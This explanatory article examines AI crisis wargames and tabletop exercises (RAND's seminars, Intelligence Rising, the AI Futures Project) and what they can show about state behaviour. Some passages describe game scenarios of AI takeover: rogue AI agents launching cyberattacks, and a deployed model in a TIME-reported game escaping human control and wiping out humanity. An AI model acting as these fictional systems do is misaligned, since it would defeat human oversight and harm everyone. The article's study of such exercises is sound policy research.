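# Wargames and tabletop exercises as evidence of how states would act in an AI crisis

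## How an AI crisis exercise works

An AI crisis exercise is a role play about an emergency involving advanced artificial intelligence (AI) or a contest over it. Participants play government officials, and in some versions company executives, and decide what to do when a rival state pulls ahead, an AI system escapes its owners' control or someone proposes a treaty. Researchers, think tanks and governments have run such exercises since 2017. Many concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as humans, though definitions vary among organisers.

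People use role play to study AI crises because there are few past cases to count, and a lone expert imagining a crisis has to think for several governments at once. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) lists five conditions that make a question suitable for role play. Three come from the policy scholar Edward Parson: the outcome depends on the interacting decisions of several actors, nobody has a good list of the available choices, and many complex organisations may have to work together. Two come from the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong: large changes are likely, and the decision makers are in conflict. A race between the United States and China to build AGI meets all five, but many other questions do not. Elizabeth Bartels, who designs games at the US research organisation RAND, wrote on the defence website War on the Rocks that games cannot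 credibly predict how a new weapon will perform, and the same presumably holds for a new AI model.

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated session, usually two to eight hours long, in which people in assigned roles discuss a scenario and decide how to respond. In a wargame, the players' decisions also change what happens next, and at least two sides have opposed aims. The contest can be political as well as military. The US Defense Department's definition, quoted in *Adaptive Engagement for Undergoverned Spaces* (Frank, Bartels and colleagues, 2022), requires that people make decisions and then "respond to the consequences of those decisions". Peter Perla's definition, listed on Wargame Developments' *Wargaming* page, adds that the players represent opposing sides. Organisers use the two labels loosely. RAND staff have called the same series of sessions both "exercises" and "games", so a session's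 format is a better guide to its type than its name.

### A session from briefing to debrief

RAND has run one exercise format often enough to make it a good example. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, with no preparation. In the sessions it reports, the players act as the Principals Committee, the US cabinet-level group that advises the President on national security. Each player represents the interests of one position but need not imitate anyone who has held it. The facilitator, who presents the scenario and runs the session, plays the National Security Advisor, who has called the meeting.

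Players are told that the exercise is set 12 to 18 months in the future. Politics, technology and known weaknesses in infrastructure are the same as today, except where the scenario changes them. The organizers therefore have much less to explain, and officials can draw on what they know about their own departments.

At the start of turn 1, a subject expert briefs the group on intelligence reports and public news about the crisis, for instance a cyberattack of unknown origin, and answers questions. The facilitator then leads the group through its objectives, the courses of action that its fictional staff have prepared, and the likely consequences of each. The group works towards a recommendation to the President.

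Turn 2 takes place later, after a week in this scenario, and the expert briefs the players again. The crisis has usually got worse, though sometimes it has only moved in an unexpected direction. In this scenario, the attackers turn out to be AI agents that nobody controls. The players reconsider their objectives and options in light of the new facts. The designers wrote both turns beforehand, so the players' advice in turn 1 does not affect what happens in turn 2.

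In the debrief at the end of turn 2, the facilitator asks the players to judge their first responses. Some sessions add "backcasting", in which the group considers what a government could have done before the crisis to prevent or soften it.

A notetaker records the discussion throughout each run (one playing of the exercise with one group). After several runs of the same scenario, RAND analysts who watched compare the notes and write an after-action report, the organisers' account of what players discussed and decided. Two things affect how far a reader can rely on the report. Notetakers record both what players asked for and what the discussion seemed to imply they needed, so some of the "findings" are the observers' inferences. The runs also differ slightly, because Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action as they gained experience.

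### Seminar-style exercises and interactive games

The RAND session is a seminar-style exercise, in which one government discusses a fixed scenario. In an interactive game, opposing teams make moves that change the situation they all face in the next turn.

The early games run by Avin and colleagues lasted four to eight turns, each covering one or two years. In every turn the players negotiated, chose some actions in private and others in public, and then heard a "world update" from the facilitator. They could launch a secret research project, poach a rival's scientists, tax a technology company or interfere with another country's networks. In one game at Cambridge, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. Its unscripted ending came in 2035, with unemployment at 17.1 per cent, China preparing a small city on Mars, and press reports that somebody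 had built AGI.

Adjudication is deciding the outcome of players' actions, such as whether a secret project works or spies get caught, by fixed rules, dice, expert judgement or a mixture. The British Ministry of Defence's *Defence Wargaming Handbook* (2017) distinguishes four kinds. In free adjudication, an umpire decides by judgement; in rigid adjudication, set rules decide; in semi-rigid adjudication, an umpire may overrule the rules; and in consensual adjudication, the participants agree on the result. The handbook warns that role play tends to push a game towards the free or consensual kinds, which is a concern for AI games because nearly all of them are role play. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that in their unstructured games, where the facilitator ruled on outcomes with occasional help from a random number generator, results depended heavily on the facilitator's own model of the world.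 As a partial remedy, they used the debrief, in which the facilitator revealed whatever had stayed hidden and players recorded any rulings they disagreed with. They later built a semi-structured version in which dice decided whether research succeeded.

Suppose the American players, facing the cyberattack, want to propose to Beijing that both countries shut down parts of their networks together. In the seminar, a notetaker writes the proposal down and the session moves on to turn 2. In the interactive game, a Chinese team receives the proposal and must judge whether it is sincere. The team may refuse, or it may accept in public and secretly keep its own systems running, which would be defection (breaking an agreement after joining it). The facilitator rules on whether the Americans find out, and the next turn starts from there.

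The two formats therefore suit different questions about states. A seminar can address what officials of one government would want to know first, which options they would favor, where departments would disagree, and whether a new fact would change their advice. It cannot address how China would respond, because nobody in the room is playing China. The players will guess, but an American official's guess about Beijing is mainly evidence about American officials. Studying bargaining, bluffing, suspicion and broken promises requires an interactive game. Such a game is often less useful for studying politics inside a government, because it has few roles for each government. The eight-player version that Avin and colleagues designed had only two US government roles, the president and the secretary of defense.

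Organisers may have reason to choose a fixed scenario even when they have the time and money for an interactive game. A fixed scenario gives every group the same problem, although the adversary never reacts to what the players do. RAND researchers decided against interactive games when they surveyed Washington's thinking on the spread of nuclear weapons. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) explains that two-sided games might each have developed differently, which would have made the participants' strategies hard to compare. Running the games would also have distracted the researchers from watching the players. Avin and colleagues later encountered the first of these problems. Because their free-form games explored many scenarios, they found it difficult to identify patterns.

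### Four purposes of a policy game

Exercises in the same format can have different purposes, and a result that is useful for one purpose may be of little use for another. In *Building Better Games for National Security Policy Analysis* (2020), Bartels sorts policy games by the kind of knowledge they produce, according to whether organisers want to explore a system, compare conditions, find new options or evaluate choices. The AI exercises do not fit neatly into these types, but they include at least an approximate example of each.

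Exploring a system means finding out which actors and pressures matter and how they connect. Avin and colleagues ran unstructured games for this purpose. They left open which organisations will shape AI, so they varied the cast across about 30 games, from defence ministries and technology companies to advocacy groups and the United Nations. The games produced a list of topics that came up at least once, including espionage, the hardware supply chain, unemployment and religion. Such a list can alert analysts to something they had missed, but it doesn't show how likely any of these things is.

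Comparing conditions means changing one feature of a game, keeping the rest the same and seeing whether the players act differently. The RAND cyberattack scenario allows a rough comparison, because the same people advise the President before and after they learn who is responsible. But the attack also spreads between the two turns, so a change in their advice could be due to the attacker's identity or the scale of the damage. A cleaner design would give separate groups the same crisis with different culprits.

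A game for finding new options is meant to produce ideas that planners do not yet have. Much of RAND's AI work has this aim. Smith and colleagues wanted to learn which capabilities players wished they had and which "playbooks" (response plans written in advance) they thought the government should prepare. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) gives similar lists, which include better biological surveillance. Such a game succeeds if a single run produces one good idea, however unrepresentative the players are.

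Evaluating choices is the most demanding purpose, since it requires a definite plan, a standard of success and enough comparable trials to tell a bad plan from bad luck. RAND's players evaluate choices in a limited sense when they weigh the courses of action that their fictional staffs put before them, but a seminar cannot show whether the chosen course would have worked. Smith and colleagues leave judgements about the best policies to later analysis of a larger number of runs. Schwabe (1994) cautioned in *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming* that gaming is not a method for solving problems and that a good game yields understanding.

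In *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, published in War on the Rocks, Bartels advises sponsors that wargames built around broad, open questions tend to produce subjects for further study, while those with focused questions more often produce specific hypotheses. RAND's questions about capabilities and playbooks are broad. Someone who wants to know whether Washington would accept a particular inspection regime will need to ask a narrower question.

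### Where the exercises came from

Avin and colleagues trace serious role play to the Prussian army's wargames of the late eighteenth century, in which two teams fought over territory on a map. During the Cold War, researchers adapted the idea to diplomacy and crisis management. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Lincoln Bloomfield organised political exercises for senior decision makers from the late 1950s through the 1960s.

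RAND's "Day After" format dates from the early 1990s, when the US Air Force sponsored the study by Millot and colleagues. Some 239 people took part in one or more of its exercises, including serving officials, congressional staff, defence consultants and journalists. Groups of six to 12 acted as advisers to the President. They began with "the day of", a critical change in the nuclear situation, moved to "the day after", when somebody had used a nuclear weapon, and finished with "the day before", months or years earlier, when policy might still have prevented it. At each step they wrote the President a decision memo. The two turns and optional backcasting in current AGI exercises come directly from this format.

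Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began running the first AI strategy role plays in 2017. By early 2020, Avin and colleagues had held more than 30 events, with three to 70 participants each, and they knew of no earlier use of role play to study AI futures. Their semi-structured version developed into Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build advanced AI. Its lead facilitators have reported on games played from September 2020 to July 2024.

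RAND is now the most prolific organiser with a published record. Rich Girven, of its AGI team, reported in 2025 that the team had run 52 sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time, which works out at about 13 people per session. The first after-action report, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), appeared that October, and others have followed. Staff at RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* have now run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and foreign partners. Philanthropic donors, including Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn, help fund the work; RAND states that they have no influence over its findings.

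## Three views of what an exercise can show

People who run and study crisis exercises disagree about what a result means. The evidence view is that players' choices are data about how people in government would behave. The preparation view is that an exercise trains people and exposes missing plans, which it can do without predicting anything. The mirror view is that an exercise mostly reflects what its designers and players already believed. Few people hold only one of these views. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution, for example, is a leading defender of the evidence view but has also described how organisations distort results to suit themselves.

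The argument is much older than AI. In 1964 Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones circulated a series of drafts at RAND about the strengths and weaknesses of crisis games, and Levine republished them in 1991 because he thought the issues were still relevant. A blog post on the exchange, *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), explains why Cold War crises suited gaming. The two superpowers' actions towards each other mattered far more than what other states did, so the organisers could invent the other states' actions, and high stakes and short deadlines meant top leaders would make the decisions themselves. A crisis over advanced AI might also pit two great powers against each other. But private companies own most of the advanced systems, and the crisis may build over months, so designers have to represent more actors and a longer period accurately.

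### Exercises as evidence of behaviour

Political scientists can seldom watch leaders make decisions, even when there are past crises to study. *Wargaming for International Relations research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) proposes games as a way around this problem. It defines a wargame as having human players, an immersive scenario, rules, and outcomes that depend on what the players do. The last requirement excludes brainstorming sessions and surveys. Strictly applied, it also excludes RAND's seminars, because their second turn is written in advance.

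Their case rests on "ecological validity", the extent to which people behave in a test as they would in the real world. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, identifies the paper's four reasons for expecting games to do well on this measure. Games absorb people more than questionnaires do. The players can be officials or officers, who resemble real decision makers more closely than the usual survey sample does. Players also interact with one another, as governments do, and they face the consequences of their own decisions.

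An exercise can lead players to do things they would not have predicted, because they have to deal with an opponent under time pressure. An analyst working alone can write that China would probably agree to a joint shutdown of networks, with no opposing team to refuse. In an exercise, American players may have to make that offer to a suspicious Chinese team and decide within ten minutes whether a vague reply means yes.

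Schneider's International Crisis Wargame Series ran for three years with 580 players, in about 115 teams of four to six, and concerned cyber weaknesses in the systems that control nuclear weapons. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, Schneider said the games had shown that cyber operations did not create fear and uncertainty but could give players misplaced confidence, which led to escalation. An analyst working without the games could easily have predicted instead that the threat of hacking would frighten leaders into escalating.

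A later series, with about 300 players so far, applies the same approach to AI. Players in a US–China crisis receive a new AI-enabled weapon and choose how to use it. Something then goes wrong with the weapon, and they choose whether to carry on. The preliminary finding is that people do not trust the AI, and that they hedge when they adopt it. Schneider repeats each game with different samples of players to learn whether a pattern is specific to one day's group or holds for people more generally.

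PolicyEd's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023), a Hoover Institution video, lists what a game needs before anyone should treat its results as answers to a question. The game must be believable enough that players act as they would in real life, and it needs the right players, enough of them, and enough runs. The scenario and rules must not predetermine the outcome, and the records must show what players did and why. According to the video, most games struggle with at least one of these requirements. For the published AI exercises, the number of runs is an obvious weakness. RAND's report on its rogue-agent scenario covers four runs, and its report on the Two Moonshots scenario covers six.

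The AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, uses games more loosely. Its best-known work is AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. According to the group's *About Us* page, it drew on experience from more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of people for the scenario, and has now run its exercise more than 30 times. Each run takes four hours and has 8 to 14 players. It begins in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms the best human programmers and China has stolen a copy.

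The group starts there because it regards April 2027 as the last point at which its scenario is anywhere close to a robust prediction. It thinks major governments are unlikely to intervene earlier, but expects them to consider extreme moves afterwards. So the players take over when extrapolating trends stops being much use and the future depends on how several actors react to one another. That is a sensible division of labour, and probably the best argument for letting exercises inform a forecast.

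The outcomes of the runs are harder to use. Most ended with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In some runs governments let the leading company do as it liked, in some Taiwan was invaded, and a few escalated to a world war. Without a tally of how often each ending occurred, this range shows that experienced people find many paths plausible, but it gives little support to any one of them. The only constant the project reports is that cyberattacks always occurred. This is less informative than it looks, because the players begin just after one country has stolen the other's most valuable software.

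Tecott, a sympathetic reader who teaches at the US Naval War College, offers the best reply to the evidence view. She accepts that games may be closer to reality than survey experiments, but points out that this does not make them close enough. It is a leap to assume that players behave as leaders would if cities and millions of lives were really at stake. She adds that behaviour in one scenario may not carry over to another, and that nobody has a reliable way to represent an adversary's thinking.

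Players' errors may also lean in one direction. Robert Rubel, who chaired the Naval War College's wargaming department, observed that players tend to be more aggressive than they would be in the real world. His *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006) gives three causes: no lives are at stake, no subordinate commanders are there to protest reckless orders, and players don't have to prepare for anything after the last move. The third cause is a concern for games about AI races, because players who all know that the game will end once somebody builds AGI have little reason to protect a reputation for keeping promises.

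Defenders can answer that a biased game may still measure a difference correctly. Suppose that real leaders would escalate in 20 per cent of crises without a certain AI weapon and in 35 per cent with it, and that playing a game adds 25 percentage points to both figures. The game will show 45 and 60 per cent. Both levels are wrong, but the 15-point effect of the weapon is right. This defence holds only if the game distorts both conditions by the same amount. If players use the weapon more freely because it is a novelty and nobody can get hurt, the difference is wrong too. The defence also applies only to exercises that compare conditions, so it does not cover a report that players rejected a treaty if there was no second condition to compare.

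Defenders of the evidence view are surprisingly reluctant to claim that games can predict. PolicyEd's video says that wargames do not predict what will happen in a crisis but can explain why and how an outcome occurred. Tecott asks why researchers who use games to find the causes of behaviour do not also get better at predicting it, at least in terms of probability. The question seems to have no good answer. Schneider herself told the Hoover Institution that the Sigma games, which American officials played about Vietnam in the 1960s, "predicted the future". The evidence view is easier to defend if its supporters accept that a well-designed game, repeated enough times, should change how likely people think an outcome is, though perhaps not by much.

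### Exercises as preparation

Girven described the aim of RAND's AGI exercises in October 2025 as "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues argue that the possible effects of AGI are so large, and their form so uncertain, that the US government is unlikely to deal with them mainly through policies made in advance. American policy will more probably develop through crises that force a response. Officials can still prepare for such crises, and when players find that a capability or response plan is missing, they identify something a government could do now.

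Smith and colleagues cite Parson's essay "What Can You Learn from a Game?" (1996) for the claim that games are useful when people do not know how the parts of a policy problem relate to one another or which factors matter. In games used this way, the players are closer to collaborators than to test subjects. Their arguments help researchers map the problem, which can be useful even if the players' final recommendation was foolish.

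Some findings from an exercise are facts about the present. Rubel describes a homeland security game in which a state emergency agency learned that it had to formally request federal help in a disaster rather than expect it to arrive automatically. Another game showed that none of the US armed services had invested enough in suppressing enemy air defences to support an early airborne assault. Players in RAND's rogue-agent scenario wanted a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and they thought the United States had not done the thinking needed to produce one. Anyone with access can check whether such a plan exists, even if they doubt that rogue agents are coming.

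In *Why Wargaming Works*, Perla and McGrady (2011) make the bolder claim that a game gives its players "synthetic experience", which affects them more like real life than like a novel or film. Players must make decisions in the story, explain them to others and deal with the results. Leaders who have done this should be better prepared for a real crisis, even if its details differ from the game's. Perla and McGrady advise designers to choose events by their consequences rather than their probability, because people dismiss unlikely disasters too easily, and experiencing one, even in a game, changes their minds.

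Perla and McGrady's evidence for the mechanism is weak. They cite an experiment in which students read either a plain or a suspenseful account of how George Washington became the first US president. Those who read the suspenseful version took longer to confirm that he had, as if they had briefly believed otherwise. Perla and McGrady admit that this "doesn't prove much". They also borrow an account of the brain in which people check a story against reality more carefully when they may have to act on it. That should make players, who must act, more sceptical than readers, but Perla and McGrady conclude that players are less sceptical. Their practical examples are mixed. They credit the US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s with helping to train the commanders who won the Pacific war, but note that a federal exercise in July 2004 did not seem to help the response to Hurricane Katrina the following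 year.

Can preparation be justified without any claim that the scenario is likely? For facts about the present, yes. Once preparation costs money or attention, some claim about likelihood has to come in. Let *p* be the chance that the crisis happens while the preparation is still useful, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the share of that loss that the preparation would prevent, and *C* the cost. Preparing is worthwhile when

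*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose a response plan costs $20 million and would prevent $5 billion, or 1 per cent, of a $500 billion loss. The plan pays for itself if the chance of the crisis is above 0.4 per cent, or one in 250. So Girven is right that RAND does not need to show that any scenario is probable. But the chance still matters, and a government that cannot prepare for everything has to decide which of RAND's scenarios to fund first. That requires a view on which is likelier, or on where preparation would achieve more.

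The term *r* also contains a prediction, since it assumes that the plan would work. Rubel argues more generally that knowledge from a game is useful only if it helps somebody choose better in a future situation. It must therefore indicate what leads to what, and he calls valid knowledge "predictive to that extent". He also thinks that a game can never be truly predictive, because chance events beyond anyone's control play too large a part in war. These claims are compatible, since a game can improve a decision without revealing how events will turn out.

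Perla and McGrady illustrate the power of narrative with the story of President Bill Clinton reading *The Cobra Event*, a novel about a biological attack, and finding it more alarming than anything in his official briefings. In March 1998 the White House ran a wargame on biological terrorism, and after a special cabinet meeting that April, Clinton asked Congress to add $294 million to the counterterrorism budget. But neither a novel nor a game can establish how probable an attack is. Clinton seems to have noticed this problem, because he asked US intelligence experts to assess the book's credibility.

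Inaccurate scenarios can also prepare people for the wrong thing. In Dark Winter, a smallpox exercise held in June 2001 with the former senator Sam Nunn playing the president, the designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others. Perla and McGrady consider that figure far too high, and it produced an epidemic that the players could barely slow. Nunn told Congress that the people playing officials had been "desperate". Organisers of later exercises applied some of the same assumptions to other diseases. AI exercises carry a similar risk. Many of RAND's players commented that an effective response to rogue agents might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so widely, but the scenario's writers had decided how widely they spread.

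The preparation view is strongest when the lessons apply to many different crises. In almost any AI emergency, officials will need to know who is responsible for an attack, who has authority to act and whether their communications are secure. The case for practising these things requires only that some serious AI crisis be reasonably likely, and RAND makes roughly that forecast when it expects policy to develop through crises.

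Girven also calls the accumulated runs "a growing empirical base" for understanding how people reason about AGI policy, which is again the evidence view. If RAND wants to use the runs this way, the objections about sample size, realism and stakes apply to RAND as much as to Schneider, whatever the stated purpose of the sessions.

### Exercises as a mirror

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in a 1987 essay that a person, however rigorous or imaginative, cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". Sceptics can apply this to the people who design exercises. The scenario and the list of options that players receive contain only what occurred to their writers. When a player tries something new, the facilitator has to judge it using ideas they already have. If a real AI crisis depends on something that nobody in the field has thought of, no exercise will include it.

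Schelling was arguing for games, however. A post on the blog Conversable Economist, *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020), quotes the passage in context. Schelling first lists some ordinary advantages of games: they hold people's attention, they let players try policies that they would not yet dare to propose, and they let a player cast as a foreign leader criticise his own government. He then says that none of these advantages shows that ordinary analysis could not, in principle, reach the same insights. But a second player with different aims can supply a thought that would never have occurred to a lone analyst, for instance by mistrusting a statement that the first player meant as reassurance.

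So the remark is a good argument for games with a free opponent, but a much weaker one for a seminar in which everybody advises the same president. The opponent also has to actually think differently. Perla and McGrady, despite their enthusiasm for wargames, say that expert teams playing the enemy are "slaves to their own worldviews". Their example is the abuse of Iraqi prisoners by American personnel at Abu Ghraib, which changed how the Arab world saw the United States. American designers of a game about the Iraq war would have found it very hard to imagine the abuse beforehand, or to propose including it if they had.

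The mirror view is more worrying when applied to adjudication. Rubel explains that where umpires rule by judgement, the organisers may decide that certain conditions have to arise by a certain point. They then look at the players' moves and work out what must have happened to produce those conditions. Rubel thinks such games can still expose defects in a plan but cannot show who would win. Tecott adds that adjudicators often work quickly and out of sight, with teaching or research goals of their own, and sometimes steer a game where they want it to go without admitting it. This criticism applies well to most AI games, because they rely heavily on a facilitator's judgement.

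Rubel watched this happen in 2000, at the Naval War College's annual Global War Game. The scenario put American forces on the brink of a war in which they would suffer terrible losses unless their commanders decided fast. A small group of experts played the national leadership. The game's directors pressured this group into making quick, aggressive decisions, and the commanders struck first and won a crushing victory. The directors wanted to know whether fast decisions win wars, but their pressure had removed the main thing that slows decisions down. The official report praised the fast decisions that computer networks had made possible. Rubel judged that the game could not support that conclusion because the national leadership had been played so unrealistically.

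Repeating an exercise does not necessarily make its findings more reliable. Rubel describes a large military organisation that pooled findings from many wargames and gave more weight to those that came up more often. But the same senior experts tended to attend game after game and repeat their comments, so one person's opinion could look like independent confirmation. RAND's runs of a scenario use different participants, which removes much of that problem. Every group still starts from much the same briefing and courses of action, so when four groups all ask for better ways to identify an attacker, they may agree partly because the scenario withholds the attacker's identity.

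Beliefs can also influence the written account. Schneider told the Hoover Institution that in the 1960s stenographers took down what players said word for word. Later reports are mostly summaries, often written for a sponsor who wants something from the game, and they tend to leave out embarrassing remarks. According to PolicyEd's video, organisations have changed rules to influence outcomes and leaked results that helped their cause. A reader with only the summary cannot easily tell what surprised the players from what the sponsor hoped to hear.

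Language models can make an exercise even more circular. Some researchers now use them as players, as Schneider's team has done in its AI game, and they can also serve as umpires. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, objects that a model's text then determines both what an actor attempts and what becomes true in the simulated world. Matlin identifies failures including opaque adjudication, escalation caused by the umpire's rulings, and a lack of strategic imagination, and concludes that no wargame using language models should inform policy or crisis response without a safety case that outsiders can audit. Human facilitators who write the scenario, play the minor countries and rule on every move have similar control, although players can argue with them.

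The most famous case is Millennium Challenge 2002, a very large US military exercise against a fictional adversary in the Persian Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy, or Red, force. He opened with a surprise attack by missiles and small boats that sank 16 American ships, including an aircraft carrier. The organisers restored the fleet and started again. According to Washingtonian, play continued for another two weeks, and the organisers barred Red from using any more unexpected tactics. Van Riper quit in protest, and the American, or Blue, force won the second round in a rout.

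Refloating the ships was easier to defend than the later decision to bar Red from using surprise. The organisers needed a fleet for the weeks of activities that remained, and umpires sometimes have good reason to reverse a result. Rubel defends the Japanese umpires who, in a wargame before the battle of Midway in 1942, revived a carrier that a very improbable dice roll had sunk. He thinks the Japanese planners' real mistake was to ignore a question, at another point in the game, about what would happen if American carriers ambushed the fleet. Barring Red from surprise was a similar mistake, because Blue's victory then could not show that its plans would work against an enemy free to act as it chose.

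Yet games can contradict the people who run them. In the opening round of Millennium Challenge, a capable opponent with freedom of action exposed a weakness that the organisers had not planned for, and the organisers got their preferred result only after they had changed the rules. The Naval War College's games of the 1920s and 1930s repeatedly indicated that a fleet sailing to relieve the Philippines would need bases on the islands along the way, but officers who favoured sailing there directly remained more influential until the mid-1930s. Organisers' beliefs often influence the results later, when somebody overrules a move or decides what to leave out of the report. A result that embarrasses its sponsor therefore deserves more weight than one that pleases it, and a list of the moves that a facilitator disallowed would be more useful to a reader than most of the findings in an after-action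 report.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to facts that somebody could in principle find out.

One question that separates these views is whether people in a game choose roughly as they would if the danger were real. The evidence view depends on this, or at least on the errors being about the same in the conditions being compared. The preparation view can hold even if people choose differently, because an exercise can still reveal that a response plan is missing.

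Another question is whether results depend more on the players or on the design. If the same people refuse a treaty under one facilitator's rules and sign it under another's, the case for the mirror view is much stronger. The case is weaker if groups of very different people keep refusing under rules that different designers wrote independently. Independence matters because many designers of AI games know one another and share assumptions about how a race would go. It also matters whether the players resemble the people who would decide in a real crisis, since an exercise full of AI researchers may only show what AI researchers would do.

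Researchers can also check whether earlier exercises resembled what states later did more closely than expert opinion at the time. Experiments on the accuracy of role-play forecasts bear on the same question. Testing the preparation view requires evidence on whether former players handled later crises better than colleagues who had never played, including crises unlike the one they rehearsed. It also requires evidence on whether governments wrote the plans that players had found missing.

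The last is how often a free opponent does something that the designers had not foreseen, and whether the facilitator lets it stand.

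## Whether players cooperate in games of an AI race

Players in AI race games cooperate a good deal, but mostly with their own side. American companies work with Washington, and Chinese companies work with Beijing. Agreements between the two sides to slow down are rare, and someone usually tries to cheat on them. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, which developed from the early role plays at Oxford and Cambridge. The games were played between September 2020 and July 2024 and total almost 200 hours. A handful went much better, and anyone drafting a treaty could learn as much from those as from the failures.

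### The rules of Intelligence Rising

The standard game has four teams, usually of two or three people. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent or Baidu. Each turn represents two years. The teams negotiate, and then each commits to its moves without knowing the others' choices. The facilitator then works out the combined results of all the moves.

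Each team gets two policy actions a turn. An action can be almost anything the players think of, from opening research centres in Africa to blockading Taiwan. The designers set the limit to make attention scarce, as it is for real leaders. A US team that uses one action to try to win the next election and the other to protect its chip supply has none left that turn for a treaty with China.

The teams also allocate their research capacity along a technology tree, a chart of which advances depend on which others. One branch covers AI that can handle language and model the world, and the other covers AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The fourth and highest level leads to radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. This can be either AGI, which in this game means a system that pursues goals on its own,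 or a broad collection of AI services with no single agent in charge. Safety technologies are also on the tree, so a team that researches them has less capacity left for reaching the top level.

Every team has a budget and scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power (roughly, its influence, its military strength and its ability to hack and resist hacking). The facilitator uses these scores, often with dice, to decide whether an action succeeds. If China tries to steal Alphabet's research, for instance, the outcome depends on both sides' cyber power and a dice roll. Teams may keep policy actions or research secret, and the facilitator then gives them the results in private, so a team can secretly break a promise unless a rival's spies find out.

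Each team has its own victory conditions, and in some endings everybody loses. A team that deploys radically transformative AI makes a safety roll to determine whether the system is safe. If several teams deploy, each rolls separately, and a single failure means a bad ending for everybody.

That last rule makes it dangerous for several teams to finish together. If each system has an independent chance *p* of being safe, the chance that *n* systems are all safe is *pⁿ*. If *p* were 80 per cent, for example, that chance would be 64 per cent with two systems and 51 per cent with three. Several teams often finish together on the final turn, for example after a breakthrough becomes public. Cooperation can therefore help in this game by raising *p*, through shared safety research, or by lowering *n*, through an agreement to build one system jointly.

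### How the facilitators reached their findings

The findings are the recollections of three people, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who ran the games, helped to design them and co-wrote the paper. The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, recounting the session and ranking 11 themes by prominence, including agreements, military threats and espionage. Facilitators filled it in for 17 of the 43 games. For about a quarter of the games, facilitators also wrote a report for the client.

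Before the study, each of the three facilitators received the forms from their own games as a reminder. Working separately, they listed the messages they thought policymakers should hear, recurring behaviour in the games, and how their own views had changed. Alexander Saeri, a co-author but not a facilitator, then led a session in which the three grouped and discussed their answers.

The paper relies on three facilitators' memories of four years of games, and they probably recall a nuclear strike or a spectacular betrayal more easily than a quiet game in which a treaty held. It mostly gives frequencies in phrases such as "in most games" or "in quite a few games", so a reader cannot work out how often the two blocs made a deal or how often a deal survived. The facilitators had also exchanged lessons for years and acknowledge that their reflections are not independent, so their agreement is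 weaker evidence than agreement among three observers who had never spoken.

In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy radically transformative AI the choice of holding back because of safety concerns, and no team ever did. This finding is more reliable than the others because facilitators who had offered this choice repeatedly would surely remember a team that accepted it.

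### A session in Paris

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, published in August 2025, describes a single game through to its end. Gruetzemacher moderated, and the 12 players, who met in Paris, were former government officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour into the session, when the game had reached 2026, the US team blocked all chip exports to China to hold back Chinese AI, presumably hoping to win the race without a fight. The moderator told the players that the ban had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which has the world's most advanced chip factories.

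Research kept going well, and human-level AI came within reach by 2027. That turn, no team put any resources into safety research. The moderator warned that an AI catastrophe was now only a matter of time, assuming the teams avoided all-out war, but that the world might escape it if they found a way to collaborate. The teams didn't collaborate, because each doubted the others' intentions. They kept funding more capable AI, since safety research was slow and expensive.

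In 2027, one team deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model began to improve itself, found security flaws that let it escape human control, and eventually wiped out humanity with a new kind of nanotechnology.

Only part of this story is evidence of how people behave. The players chose to ban the exports, spend nothing on safety that turn and deploy. The moderator and the rules supplied the rest, including the danger to Taiwan, the speed of research and human extinction. TIME notes that the people behind Intelligence Rising expect immensely powerful and probably dangerous AI within a few years, and that the rules reflect this view. Gruetzemacher hoped the players would leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong", so he had some reason to want a frightening ending.

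The players' choices are still informative, because the moderator was pushing them toward cooperation and safety. Participants in experiments often try to do what the organiser seems to want, and players eager to please this one would have signed an agreement and funded safety research. Instead, one team deployed even though the players had heard a direct warning. This was only one game with 12 people, but the facilitators describe the same sequence of mistrust, neglected safety work and hurried deployment in the other games.

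### Blocs, attacks and broken agreements

Teams usually grouped themselves by nationality. The players of the Chinese government and the Chinese company spent most of their turns planning together at the same table, although nobody had told them to and the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams. The US government's players had more trouble. They often spent the early turns persuading American companies to join a common strategy, and the companies tended to want something in return, such as lighter regulation. American companies also acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did. Towards the end, China often nationalised its company, while the United States more commonly formed a public–private partnership in which the company often kept the final decision about deployment.

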